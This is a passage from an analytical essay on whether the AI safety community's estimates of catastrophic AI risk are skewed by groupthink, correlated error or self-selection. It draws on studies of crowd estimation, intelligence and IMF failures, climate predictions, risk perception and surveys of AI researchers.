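Correlation strengthens this effect. With bell-curve errors and a well-founded estimate of 1%, the independent hundred would report 1.0% on average and the correlated hundred 3.6%. Most people who estimate AI risk, including most of the safety leaders who answered the 2026 survey, put it below 50%. If they are right that it is below 50%, a like-minded group's reports will be too high on average, in percentage points.

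This partly supports the critics, and it can matter in practice. In the 1% case with tenfold errors, a government that set its safety budget in proportion to the probability such a group reports would spend about nine times the right amount half the time and a tenth of it the other half, which averages to 4.6 times the right amount. But the chance that the community has overestimated the risk is still one half, so this does not support a critic's claim that it probably has.

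The effect isn't specific to the AI safety community, since it would also inflate the average report of an equally unreliable group of sceptics. But it affects how one should summarize a set of answers. The safety leaders' median was 25% and their mean 34%. If answers were scattered symmetrically in odds around 25%, as widely as the middle half of the leaders' answers suggests, that alone would give a mean of about 30%. The median largely avoids this distortion, as does an average taken on a logarithmic scale.

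Psychologists met a related problem when they studied how well people judge probabilities. One line of research found people too cautious, while another found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that both findings can arise from the same judgements if random error disturbs otherwise accurate opinions. Which finding appears depends on how the researcher sorts the data.

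Suppose the hundred people with correlated errors answer many questions whose well-founded odds scatter around even odds with a standard deviation of one power of ten. On questions with a well-founded estimate of 1%, their average report is 3.6%, so they look too cautious. But on questions where they reported 1%, the well-founded estimates centre on about 5.4%, so the same group looks overconfident.

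A critic who infers from a high p(doom) that it is probably an overestimate is sorting estimates by report. The correction then depends on the distribution of well-founded estimates for comparable questions, so the critic again has to choose a prior. Some psychologists doubt that noise explains the overconfidence found in experiments. Harvey (1997) objects that people who call overconfidence a statistical artefact seem to use the word for something other than what psychologists set out to explain. That dispute is about how much of the observed bias comes from noise, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

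### Discounting a view is not reversing it

If readers conclude that the community's figure is uninformative, its error variance *v* in the formula becomes enormous and its weight falls to zero. The sceptic then returns to 0.1% and the worried reader to 50%, and neither has any reason to move past that starting estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many people into AI safety, argued in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) that if the world's greatest fool says the sun is shining, that doesn't make it dark outside. To be reliably wrong about the weather, the fool would have to know what the weather was. Similarly, if members of the AI safety community have bad reasons for believing that the risk is high, their belief is not evidence that the risk is low. Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the same reasoning implies that silly arguments for complacency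 are not evidence of danger.

Scott Alexander's reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, accepts the principle but argues that exposing bad reasons for a belief can still lower one's confidence in it. He imagines two Mormon archaeologists who make equally strange claims. One says that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. Alexander would take the second claim more seriously, because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first whether or not it is true. If he then learned that many Mormons also had a religious reason to believe the Zulu claim, he would lose interest in that claim too. His confidence could fall back to its level before he heard the claim, but no lower.

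Karnofsky's most extreme example has the same limit. The prior centres on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has a value of *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. The wilder the claim, the less it counts, yet the result never drops below zero. (Ord objected that bell curves are the wrong model for such extravagant claims.)

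Commenters on Alexander's post describe two exceptions. One is a speaker, such as a habitual liar, whose statements tend to be the opposite of the truth. The AI safety community would be like this only if its estimates of risk went up when the evidence for danger got weaker, which is a much stronger charge than groupthink. The other exception is a failed search. If motivated people have looked hard for evidence of something and found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. A critic could try this argument against the AI safety community, but would have to examine what its members have found, because their like-mindedness doesn't show that.

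A reader can correct for a known bias before weighing the estimate. If someone showed that the community typically makes the odds ten times too high, its reported odds of 1 to 10 (about 9%) would point to 1 to 100 (about 1%). A reader who had started at 9% should then move down to 2.3%, even though the community also said 9%, because the corrected estimate is lower than the reader's own.

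## Evidence from other like-minded groups and from shared traits

Nobody can directly measure any bias in the AI safety community's estimate of AI risk, because people disagree about what a well-founded estimate would be. But other like-minded groups have settled on an answer and later found out how wrong they were. If nearly all of them had exaggerated the dangers they studied, critics would have good grounds to expect the same of the AI safety community.

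### Bettors who shared an error

Football bettors share an error whose direction is known. Bookmakers handicap the stronger team, the favourite, with a point spread. If the spread on the New England Patriots against Pittsburgh is 6.5 points, a bet on the Patriots pays only if they win by seven points or more. An accurate spread gives both sides of the bet an even chance, so bettors as a group have no reason to prefer favourites.

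Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, followed fans who wagered more than $20,000 over a season of professional football. The researchers raised the spreads so that the underdog was the better bet. According to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans still chose favourites 89% of the time. Warning bettors that the spreads were too high lowered this only to 83%. The bias also grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that bettors explained their results in ways that reinforced intuitive choices, perhaps by crediting wins to insight and dismissing losses as bad luck.

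Simmons describes the likely cause in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. People first think about who will win the game, usually the favourite, and they rarely talk themselves out of that first impression when they turn to the spread. In a contest with 239 predictions, every one of his colleagues at the Wharton business school picked significantly more favourites than underdogs, despite their expertise. But when Simmons and his co-authors asked bettors to estimate the difference in points instead of choosing a side, the bias disappeared.

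So a crowd can share an error that reliably goes in the same direction. But these fans came from different parts of the country and were not a close-knit community. They shared an intuition that most people have about sport. In the notation used earlier, their error belongs to *m*, the bias people bring to a question whichever group they belong to, not to *g*, the part that one community adds. The researchers could tell the error's direction because they had rigged the spreads and knew which bet was better. A critic of AI risk estimates would need to find a similar habit of thought and show that it raises the estimates.

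### What changes when members see each other's answers

The bettors' error did not depend on contact between them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what contact adds. They split 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve, sat them in separate cubicles and had them answer each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times. Between rounds, students saw their group's average answer on two questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the last two. The researchers paid for accuracy, not agreement, so students had no reason to follow the others unless they thought the others might know better.

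Seeing other answers made the students more confident and greatly reduced the spread within a group, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored this from 0 to 6, where 6 means that half of the twelve answers lie on each side of the truth and 0 means that the truth lies outside their range. Seeing other answers lowered the score by about one point.

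The students' first answers, given before they had seen anyone else's, already had a lean:

| Question | True value | Average in powers of ten | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 132 | 2,644 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border, in km | 734 | 338 | 1,959 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 8,178 | 26,773 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 174 | 838 |
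| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 285 | 1,017 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 6,039 | 135,051 |

On all six questions, the students' average answer was too low when taken in powers of ten, typically by about a third, and too high when taken as a plain average. Most students guessed low, but a few guessed so high that they pulled the plain average far above the truth. Someone could use the same answers to argue that Zurich students underestimate Swiss crime or that they overestimate it. Averaging in powers of ten worked better here. Measured on that scale, the average beat individual first answers 77% of the time, while the plain average beat them only 21% of the time.

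Seeing others' estimates did not create the groups' bias, and when it did change a group's estimates, the direction depended on what the researchers showed them. Students who saw the plain average tended to revise upward because a few wild guesses had inflated it. This brought their group slightly closer to the truth because most of them had started too low. If they had started too high, revising upward would have taken them further away.

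Lorenz and colleagues did not let the students talk to each other. Discussion among like-minded people tends to strengthen the views they already hold, so worried people become more worried and relaxed people more relaxed. Psychologists call this group polarization. It can make a mistaken view more extreme, but it doesn't show whether the original view was mistaken.

Contact within a like-minded group can also make its members more accurate. In two web experiments reported in *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), people exchanged estimates on factual questions with others who shared their politics. Their beliefs became more accurate and less polarized, although theories of polarization imply that such groups should drift to extremes. Individuals' beliefs became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous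 as You Think*.

Accuracy improved because people with more accurate beliefs revised them less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three party members say 110, 130 and 180, an average of 140. The most accurate member stays at 110, while the other two move halfway to the average, to 135 and 160. The new average is 135, closer to the truth, though all three still overestimate. If they had started at 90, 70 and 20, the same process would have raised their average from 60 to 65, so the group becomes more accurate whichever side of the truth it starts on.

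Becker cautions that participants had a reason to be accurate, and that groups that want to stir up controversy may behave differently. The experiment therefore can't show that exchanging views has improved the AI safety community's estimates. It does show that echo chambers don't always make estimates worse, though critics who use the term usually assume they do.

### Influential members

Some experiments find that contact helps a group and others find that it hurts. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, traced part of the disagreement to two things: how unequal the members' influence is, and how their first answers are spread. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks, using a simple model of a group with one especially influential member:

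group's estimate = ω × leader's estimate + (1 − ω) × plain average

If ω is 0, everyone counts equally. If it is 1, the leader decides alone. The model gives every member the same chance of being the leader, so the group's estimate is the same on average whatever the value of ω. What grows with ω is the variance. If one person's estimate has variance σ², the group's has

σ² × (ω² + (1 − ω²)/*n*)

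For 50 independent people and an ω of one third, the variance is 0.129σ², so the group is about as reliable as eight independent people with equal influence. Like correlated errors, dependence on one leader raises the variance without changing the average error.

The spread of first answers complicates this. In most of the tasks, as in Zurich, a few very high guesses pulled the plain average up, so most members were below it. A leader chosen at random will therefore usually pull the group's figure down, which tends to help if the average was too high and hurt if it was too low. Almaatouq and colleagues accordingly find that concentrated influence works better when a group's answers are widely scattered or too high, while equal influence works better when they are close together and too low.

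The estimates of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 are skewed in the same direction. But communities don't choose their most influential writers at random. To find out whether those writers have raised or lowered the AI safety community's estimates, one would have to compare the estimates of its most influential members with those of the others.

### Iraqi weapons and the financial crisis

Professional communities that assess danger resemble the AI safety community more than students guessing the length of a border do. Two official inquiries into such communities found the same underlying problem behind opposite mistakes.

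In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed groupthink. It found that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence that Iraq had no active weapons programmes, and that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions.

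The International Monetary Fund (IMF) watches for threats to the world's economies, but its staff gave little clear warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, lists "a high degree of groupthink" among the causes of this failure. The staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists who trusted market discipline to keep banks out of serious trouble. The report also lists other causes, including weak analytical methods and too much deference to the authorities in large countries.

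| | US intelligence on Iraq | IMF before the financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | Iraq had active weapons programmes | A major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely |
| Warning from inside | The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the nuclear claim | Chief economist Raghuram Rajan warned in 2005 that financial innovation could increase risk |
| Error | Danger overestimated | Danger underestimated |

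The Senate committee's comparison is especially useful because the committee measured the agencies' judgements against the evidence they had at the time, which is the benchmark adopted earlier for AI risk, as well as against what inspectors later found. The comparison is less clear for the IMF, since a crisis can happen even when the evidence supported only a low probability. But the evaluators faulted the staff for how they had handled the warning signs they had, as well as for failing to predict the crash.

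US intelligence on Iraq had also erred in the other direction. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than the agencies had believed. The presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in 2005 that this failure had made analysts wary of underestimating Iraq again. So within about a decade, the same profession underestimated Iraq's programme and then overestimated it, partly because of the first error.

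Critics of the AI safety community can't use the theory of groupthink to show which way it errs either. The psychologist Irving Janis, who developed the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), drew on cases such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor. One of the main symptoms he identified is an illusion of invulnerability, which makes a group too optimistic and too willing to take risks. But Janis was mostly writing about groups that judged their own plans, and the AI safety community mostly judges other people's, so his cases don't establish that it is too optimistic.

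### Climate scientists and the charge of alarmism

Climate scientists, like AI safety researchers, have been accused of alarmism. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, compared that charge with the record. They concluded that scientists had underpredicted at least some important effects of warming, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For example, Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2007 that sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had implied less than 2.

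Brysse and her co-authors attribute the pattern to professional norms. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they fear losing credibility if a dramatic claim proves wrong. They therefore ask for stronger evidence before announcing an alarming result than before announcing a mild one. This is a reason to expect them to err towards understatement, but it depends on what the norms are, not on how widely scientists share them.

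Climate scientists are not this cautious in all their predictions. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to fourteen when the researchers adjusted for differences between the projected and actual drivers of warming, such as greenhouse gas concentrations. So the same profession could be too cautious about sea level but roughly right about temperature. A well-documented tendency in one community may not carry over to the next question it studies, let alone to another community.

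### How much these cases can establish

Iraq, the IMF and the climate assessments show that like-minded groups can err in both directions, but three cases are too few to show how often such groups exaggerate danger. Suppose the cases were a random sample of the mistakes like-minded groups make about danger, and that every possible share of overestimates was equally plausible beforehand. One overestimate and two underestimates would then give a 95% range of 7% to 81% for the share of overestimates.

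The famous cases of like-minded groups misjudging a danger are not a random sample. Governments and institutions set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, and they rarely investigate why a group was right. They are also more likely to investigate a danger that experts missed, because it leaves victims and losses to explain, than one that experts exaggerated, which may lead only to wasted money or to precautions that seem to have worked. The overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs is an exception because it helped to justify a war. Famous cases may therefore make underestimates look more common than they are, so defenders of the AI safety community can't use them to show that its estimate of AI risk is probably too low.

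To measure how often like-minded groups overestimate danger, researchers would have to choose groups before knowing how their estimates turned out, score how alike the members were, and record the size and direction of every error, however small. They would also need diverse groups for comparison. If 70% of like-minded groups overestimated danger and 70% of diverse groups did too, like-mindedness would not explain the overestimates.

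### The white male effect

Critics sometimes point to who the members are instead of how closely they agree. Bristow and colleagues reported the complaint that the AI safety community consists mostly of affluent, highly educated white men. Research on risk perception mostly suggests that such people tend to see less danger than others do. The community's makeup would be a reason to expect an overestimate if they tended to see more.

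*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a survey of 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men rated the risks lower on average than white women, non-white men or non-white women did, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect. Most of the effect came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. The remaining white men's ratings differed little from everyone else's. The 30% were better educated, had higher incomes and were more conservative than the other respondents, and they trusted institutions and experts more.

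Later researchers have looked for the cause in values and social position. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) surveyed about 1,800 Americans and found that white men's lower perceived risk came mainly from those with hierarchical and individualistic values. They argue that such people dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities and roles that matter to them. In Sweden, Olofsson and Rashid (2011) found no significant difference in perceived risk between men and women, which they link to greater equality between the sexes, although people with a foreign background saw more risk than native Swedes. So being white and male doesn't lower perceived risk everywhere or for everyone.

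Surveys about AI have found the usual gender gap. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 how the technology would affect the United States over the next twenty years. Among the men, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the women. Men in the general public were also more optimistic than women. But these answers don't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone can expect large benefits and still think a catastrophe is possible.

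If the AI safety community's demographics have their usual effect, they should therefore lower its risk estimates. That doesn't prove the estimates are too low, because either men's or women's ratings could be closer to the well-founded estimate. Members of the community also worry about AI unusually much for their demographic group, so averages for white men may be a poor guide to their views. Still, a critic who blames the community's demographics for a high p(doom) has to explain why they would have the opposite of their usual effect.

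### Experts on hazards in their own field

Another shared trait is technical knowledge. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. But the experts ranked X-rays as riskier than the League's members did, seventh rather than twenty-second.

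Scientists' views of risk also vary by field and employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed about a thousand scientists and engineers on nuclear power and nuclear waste. Physicists, chemists and engineers saw less risk than life scientists. This might mean that people closest to a technology understand its safeguards better, or that they grow too comfortable with it. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it measured opinions, not their accuracy.

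The evidence that experts perceive less risk than other people is also weaker than commonly believed. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little support for the claim that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Some of the studies compared mostly male experts with the public without accounting for gender or other demographic differences, so the apparent effect of expertise might have been partly the white male effect.

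AI developers make a better comparison for the AI safety community because, like its members, they tend to be highly educated and technically trained, and many live in the same few cities. Most are also men, and the World Economic Forum estimated from LinkedIn data in 2018 that women made up 22% of AI professionals. Yet developers often reach the opposite conclusion about the danger. In Field's survey, respondents from industry leaned toward calling catastrophic AI risks overstated, while the few safety researchers strongly disagreed.

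Traits that the AI safety community shares with developers can't by themselves explain why the community is so much more worried. They could still distort both groups' estimates by the same amount, but then the developers' lower estimates would need the same correction. A critic who thinks something raises the community's estimates in particular has to look for something most developers lack, such as its members' reasons for joining.

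## Selection for alarm

People who think AI is harmless rarely spend their careers trying to make it safe. Most members of the AI safety community presumably worried about the risk before they joined, and this gives critics a better argument than like-mindedness does, because it supplies a direction. Written out premise by premise, it goes like this:

1. People join the community, and stay in it, partly because they already think the risk is high.
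2. Part of what makes an estimate high is error, so people with high estimates tend to have more positive errors than other people.
3. So the community's average error is higher than that of the population it comes from.
4. That population's average error is about zero.
5. So the community overestimates the risk.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to three groups. They write that many AI researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues reinforce this belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do terrible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think the reinforcement is even stronger in the safety community. The third group is forecasters, who overlap with effective altruism. Worry about AI may draw people into forecasting, which would tilt the group toward alarm even if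 no individual forecaster were biased.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the tilt should last. A few elections would expose a bias towards incumbents among election forecasters, but hardly any evidence can expose a similar bias in beliefs about extinction. They therefore suspect that people who forecast extinction risk mostly keep the views they started with.

Some effective altruists have the same worry about their own movement. They point out that the case for AI risk rests largely on qualitative arguments. If people who find such arguments convincing join and the rest leave, the members will agree with each other whether or not the arguments are sound.

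Line 1 is hard to doubt. Lines 2 and 3 almost follow from the definition of error, because the well-founded estimate is the same for everybody. If the community's estimate is higher than the population's, its error is higher by the same amount, however the gap arose. Selection adds an explanation of the gap. Members might give higher estimates because they have learned something others haven't, but if they were already worried when they joined, the gap would exist even if nobody had learned anything.

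That leaves line 4, which critics tend not to state.

### The top tenth

Suppose the AI risk estimates of everyone who might plausibly have joined the community follow a bell curve when plotted as odds on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The curve is centred on odds of 1 to 100 (about 1%) and has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the middle half of these people give estimates between 0.4% and 2.5%. The 10% with the highest estimates join, and joining doesn't change their estimates.

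Under these assumptions, the community consists of everyone whose estimate is above about 5.5%. The average of the top tenth of a bell curve lies 1.755 standard deviations above the centre, which here is 1.755 × 0.6 = 1.05 powers of ten. The community's average is therefore about 10%, with odds 11 times the population's. Estimates also vary much less within the community than across the population. Their standard deviation is 0.41 times the population's, or about 0.25 powers of ten, and the middle half run from 7% to 13%.

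Selection on belief makes the community in this model both unusually worried and unusually uniform in its views, even though no member has influenced another. A visitor might mistake this for groupthink.

Whether the members are wrong depends on the population they came from:

| Well-founded estimate | Population's average error | Community's average error | Community's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 (1%) | 0 | +1.05 | 11 times too high |
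| 1 to 10 (9%) | −1 | +0.05 | almost exactly right |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | −2 | −0.95 | 9 times too low |

The same people join for the same reason in every row. Selection determines how far their estimates are from the population's, but their distance from the well-founded estimate also depends on the population's error.

This still leaves the critic with a respectable argument. Line 4 asks for more than the critic needs, since the community overestimates the risk unless the population underestimates it by a factor of more than 11. Suppose a reader thinks the population is as likely to be too high as too low, and describes its possible error with another bell curve. The reader's confidence that the community overestimates then depends on how far off the population might be. The last column shows the same calculation for a weaker kind of selection:

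| Standard deviation of the population's possible error | Confidence in an overestimate, strict selection | Confidence in an overestimate, looser selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a factor of 3) | 98% | 85% |
| 1 (a factor of 10) | 85% | 70% |
| 2 (a factor of 100) | 70% | 60% |

So selection on belief, unlike correlated error, is a reason to expect an overestimate. It is a strong reason for readers who think outside opinion is accurate to within a factor of three, but a fairly weak one for readers who think it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred about an unprecedented technology.

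### How strict the selection is

Nobody checks estimates at the door. People also join because a friend did, because they like the mathematics or because they need a job. Suppose the tenth who join are those most inclined to, and that this inclination has a correlation *r* with their estimate of the risk. Then:

displacement = *r* × 1.755 × 0.6

When *r* is 0.5, the community's average estimate is 0.53 powers of ten above the population's, a factor of 3.4 in odds. Its standard deviation is 0.53, slightly less than the population's 0.6. The last column of the table is based on these figures.

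The surveys look more like this looser version. In AI Impacts' latest survey of AI authors, according to Portfolio, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. If the logarithms of their odds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.7 powers of ten. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave median odds about three times as high, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the AI authors can stand in for the population, the leaders are somewhat more worried than average and nearly as divided, whereas strict selection would have made them much more worried and far more uniform.

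The AI authors are an imperfect stand-in, because many people come to AI safety from philosophy, policy or elsewhere. The 2100 deadline, which applied only to the leaders, may also make the gap look smaller than it is.

If colleagues strongly reinforced each other's beliefs after joining the field, people who had spent longer in it should give more extreme answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. Time in the field had no significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. This counts against reinforcement among AI researchers in general, though the safety community could be different.

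### Outsiders are selected too

For line 4 to hold, some group of outsiders must have estimates that are right on average. The general public's answers are too unstable to fill this role. Grace and colleagues note that college graduates' estimates in one study changed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Critics more often appeal to sceptical commentators, superforecasters or people who build AI, but each of these groups has its own selection effects.

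People who think the risk is small usually have no reason to write about it, so sceptics who write about it regularly probably have stronger views than the many who stay silent. In the model, the bottom tenth of the population would form a community 1.05 powers of ten below the average, with the same narrow spread as the worried community. If the population average were right, these sceptics' odds would be too low by a factor of 11, and they would find each other's agreement just as reassuring as the worried community does.

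Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Most things change little over such periods, so a forecaster who habitually expects little change will usually do well. That habit may mislead them about a technology that could change a great deal over decades. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, makes the related point that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to long-range and radically new ones.

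The same review compares forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of what people can. The superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records and a much stronger interest in AI, gave the same chance by about 2029, using the same definition. 80,000 Hours suspects that Samotsvety's members are selected to think AI is a big deal, but notes that they know more about it. Samotsvety also answered in 2023, after ChatGPT had led many people to expect AGI sooner. Selection, knowledge and timing could each explain part of the 18-year gap.

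It is also unclear whether selection has raised or lowered forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that worry draws people into forecasting. One reply from within effective altruism is that worry also draws people out of forecasting, because a good forecaster who comes to think AI is very dangerous may leave to work on AI safety. The forecasters who remain would then be less worried than those who left.

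Developers probably lean towards optimism, because a person who expects AI to go badly has a reason not to build it. 80,000 Hours says that leaders of AI companies are "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", though it adds that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Portfolio reports that 56% of the American AI experts in Pew's survey expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 17% of American adults. Experts may well know more about the benefits, but people who expect AI to be beneficial are also more likely to enter the field.

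### Believing in AI's power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about AI researchers depends on a link between thinking AI is powerful and thinking it is dangerous. An older survey lets us look at that link. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be if such machines existed:

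| Group | Share who replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "extremely good" | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 20% | 8% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 31% | 6% |

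The AGI conferences attracted people committed to building general AI. Compared with the most-cited authors, they expected it ten years sooner and gave higher probabilities to both extremes. This fits the link between believing in AI's power and seeing more room for it to go very well or very badly. Their odds of catastrophe were 3.6 times those of the most-cited authors, which is the size of gap that loose selection on belief would produce.

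Participants at the philosophy conference put the probability of catastrophe at 18%, though Müller and Bostrom describe them as often critical of big claims about easy progress in AI. Perhaps they had thought more about what could go wrong, or perhaps people who worry about AI are drawn to the philosophy of AI. In either case, belief in rapid progress can't be the only difference between worried and relaxed groups.

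In the persuasion tournament, specialists in nuclear and biological risk, who had not chosen AI as their field, gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk, as Grace and colleagues report. So choosing AI as a career seems to account for little of the gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Choosing to study catastrophes of any kind might account for more, though the specialists may also have learned something from studying them. The groups were small, so the order of the three experts' medians could be due to chance.

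### A selection argument about dates

AI Impacts once applied the argument from selection to a different question, when human-level AI would arrive, and what has happened since shows how line 4 can go wrong. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argued that AI experts' predicted dates were probably too early, and those of AGI researchers even more so, by something like decades. The reason given was that people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI.

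The evidence came from public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reported that among predictions made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. About 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

She considered three explanations:

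- Selection. AGI researchers would then look like the most optimistic part of the AI field.
- The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. This would shrink all the waiting times by a similar proportion, for instance by half.
- Expertise. Those closest to the work might see something that others haven't yet noticed. They would then avoid some dates that other researchers still give, or their dates would cluster more tightly.

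All three fitted the data roughly equally well. Grace thought that selection must explain some of the gap, but she couldn't tell how much.

AI Impacts also conceded that expertise might be responsible, but it thought most of the bias was in the smaller, selected group because the groups left behind were much larger. This reasoning holds for bias caused by selection. In the model above, when the top tenth leaves, the average of the other nine tenths falls by only 0.12 powers of ten, while those who left exceed the old average by 1.05. But the people left behind may share an error unrelated to selection, in which case a large group can be just as wrong as a small one.

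AI Impacts went on to survey the wider field four times. It asked authors at leading AI venues when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, the last from Portfolio:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
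| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 2098 |

(The latest publication gives 2059 instead of 2060 for 2022.)

In eight years, the wider field's forecast for when machines will beat people at every task moved 19 years closer, to 2042. That shift is about as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers that AI Impacts had attributed mainly to selection. The new date is also close to 2040, the date AGI conference attendees gave in Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey, even though that survey's question only required machines to match a typical person in most professions.

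None of this proves that the AGI researchers were right, because both groups could be too early. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists, while 52% said it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two columns also differ by more than half a century on what sound like similar events, so neither column's dates deserve much trust.

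The surveys show why the wider field was not a neutral benchmark. Someone could have argued in 2016 that AGI researchers' forecasts were too early because most AI researchers gave later dates, but most AI researchers have since abandoned those later dates. The selection was probably real, but it would show that AGI researchers' forecasts were too early only if the wider field was right on average, and the field's own later forecasts imply that it was not.

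The population could be right about dates and wrong about the probability of catastrophe, or the reverse. But the wider field has moved towards the worried group on catastrophe too. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the main question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

### Who answers surveys

Sorting people into communities distorts the overall picture of opinion only when some groups speak more than others. AI Impacts counted 41 public predictions about human-level AI since 2000, of which 29 came from AI or AGI researchers. Surveys of whole fields should be more balanced, but only if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

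Some sceptics refuse on principle to answer surveys about AI risk. When Müller and Bostrom invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, he answered that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many were asked from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. If many researchers decline for the reasons Dreyfus and Dietterich gave, the surveys exaggerate how worried the field is.

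Others ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that junior people would be overrepresented as a result. Grace and colleagues found some support for her guess, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general. But seniority made little difference to the answers about catastrophe, so the imbalance probably didn't change the result much.

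For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. With so few replies, the true share of the field that would put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't reply would, to about 95%, if all of them would.

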